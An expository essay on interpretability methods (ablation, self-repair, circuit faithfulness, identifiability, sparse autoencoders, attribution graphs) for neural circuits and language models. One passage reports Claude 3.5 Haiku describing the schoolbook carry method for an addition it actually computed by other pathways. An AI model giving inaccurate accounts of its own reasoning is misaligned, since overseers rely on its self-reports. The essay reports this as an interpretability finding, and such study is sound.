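Ablation tests whether a part matters, but it also changes the conditions in which the other parts work. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy and colleagues (2015) explained why suddenly silencing a region called Nif disrupts a zebra finch's song, even though the song recovers within days after Nif is permanently damaged.

Nif sends signals to HVC, another region that helps control song. Suddenly losing these signals disturbed HVC, and the song recovered as HVC's activity returned to normal. The silencing experiment alone would have suggested that the bird can't sing without Nif.

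When part of a language model is removed, later parts can compensate within the same run, without any change to the weights. Researchers who removed the attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to GPT-2's answer found that other heads, which had contributed little before, took over much of the copying. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across several families of models. It is usually incomplete, varies between prompts and sometimes overshoots.

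Some of this compensation needs no backup parts, because transformers rescale activity before producing an answer. In a simplified version, suppose the activity is a pair of numbers, the first of which measures support for the right answer, and the model divides both by the length of the pair, √(x² + y²). If one head contributes (3, 4) and the rest of the model contributes another (3, 4), the total is (6, 8) and its length is 10, so the answer's score is 6/10. Removing the head leaves (3, 4) with a length of 5, so the score is still 3/5, even though the head supplied half of the support for the answer.

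Removing parts in pairs can reveal some of this compensation. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two connections as

effect of changing both − effect of changing the first − effect of changing the second

If either of two connections is enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour changes only when both are changed. The largest network in the test set has 1,520 connections, which make about 1.15 million pairs. Disrupting a behaviour with three backups would require removing even larger groups of connections.

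In the opposite test, researchers keep a proposed circuit and replace the signals from everything outside it. They call the circuit faithful if the model's output stays nearly the same. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits also gives the full model's answer more often on new prompts.

Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits found by four automated methods on four language-model tasks, and the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs. In a separate test, they edited circuits that people had identified. On a task that involves comparing years, the score ranked the worse edited circuit higher 53.4 percent of the time when zeros replaced the signals from outside the circuit. In 100 selected cases where the ranking was wrong, restoring some of the full model's signals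 corrected 96. The altered signals therefore explain at least some of the errors.

Other errors come from comparing two different measures. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51 percent and "John" 49 percent. A circuit that gives them 49 and 51 percent has nearly the same probabilities but the wrong answer, while one that gives "Mary" 95 percent has the right answer but very different probabilities. The first circuit scores higher on faithfulness, and the second scores higher on Geng and colleagues' measure. Their measure also replaces the signals outside the circuit, so it doesn't show how the circuit works in the intact model. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

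A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five language models. Removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks usually damaged performance seriously. But for circuits found by EAP-IG, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the circuits shared the same MLP blocks, which seem to be useful for almost any task. Someone who tested only addition could have mistaken this general machinery for an addition circuit, much as someone could infer a "Donkey Kong transistor" from the chip lesions.

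Removing a task's individual neurons hurt that task much more than removing another task's neurons did, but different examples of the same task used mostly different neurons. The neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89 percent for heads and blocks. Li and Subramani conclude that heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate a task, but that neurons are too fine-grained to give a general description of it.

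### Several explanations for one network

Li and Subramani also compared the circuits that EAP-IG and a second method found for the same task. Only 23 percent of the parts that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent, so the result depended more on the method than on the task. One of the methods may be wrong, but a network can also have several circuits that are each enough to produce a behaviour.

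An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied identifiability in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, then looked for every circuit, or part of the network, that could produce the right outputs alone, and every way to interpret each circuit as logic gates. They found many working circuits in one network and many valid interpretations of a single circuit. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not single out one explanation either, because several algorithms could match the same network.

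For example, the following formulas both compute xor:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

If a network contains units for both routes, an investigator could keep either and discard the other. This differs from the degeneracy found in crabs because here one fully known network supports several explanations. Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation needs to be unique if it supports good predictions and interventions. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer who wants to control the output, but not for predicting what happens when one route fails, because the explanations lead to different predictions about that failure.

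The features that sparse autoencoders find in a language model's activity are not unique either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on the same part of a language model from different random starting points and found that they shared only about 30 percent of their features. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that some features can be divided further, such as a feature for Einstein that could be broken into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Hu and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2026 result, in which individual features changed between autoencoders but the groups of directions they occupied were more stable.

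Even when a best circuit exists, finding it may take too long. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions in computer science, many circuit-finding problems have no efficient method that works for every network. These include finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Several of the problems remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

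These proofs concern the worst case, so particular networks may be much easier. Some weaker questions are also easy to answer. Suppose a researcher lists the 144 heads in any order and removes them from the top. If the full model works and the model without any heads fails, then at some point removing one more head must break the behaviour. A binary search finds such a point in at most eight tests. The circuit left just before that point still works and includes at least one head it needs, but it may also include many that do nothing.

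### Tracing a language model's answers

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied circuit analysis to a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, first trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made of features that are mostly inactive and often easier to label than neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. The calculation holds the attention patterns fixed, so that the effects add up:

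input to a feature = sum of (activity of an earlier feature × its weight) + remainder

The remainder includes what the substitute does not reproduce. The researchers removed weak connections, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". Because changing the intermediate step changed the answer as predicted, this is much stronger evidence that the model uses that step than decoding "Texas" alone would have been.

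The model's method of addition was less familiar. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the size of the total while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model generated a description of the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. An investigator who trusted this description would have looked for a chain of adders, each passing its carry to the next.

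These explanations give more information about what the parts do than a list of important connections can. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even a good graph covers only the model's computation on one prompt, and it doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words. Researchers have to check whether the same pathways handle other sums before they can conclude that the model uses a general method of addition.

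Work in 2026 suggests that generalising from one prompt to a whole task may be difficult. Li and Subramani examined circuits made of learned features and found preliminary evidence that these, too, were not both consistent within a task and specific to it. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) accept the evidence that language models contain circuits for multi-step reasoning, but judge that current methods are still far from explaining all of the models' behaviour.
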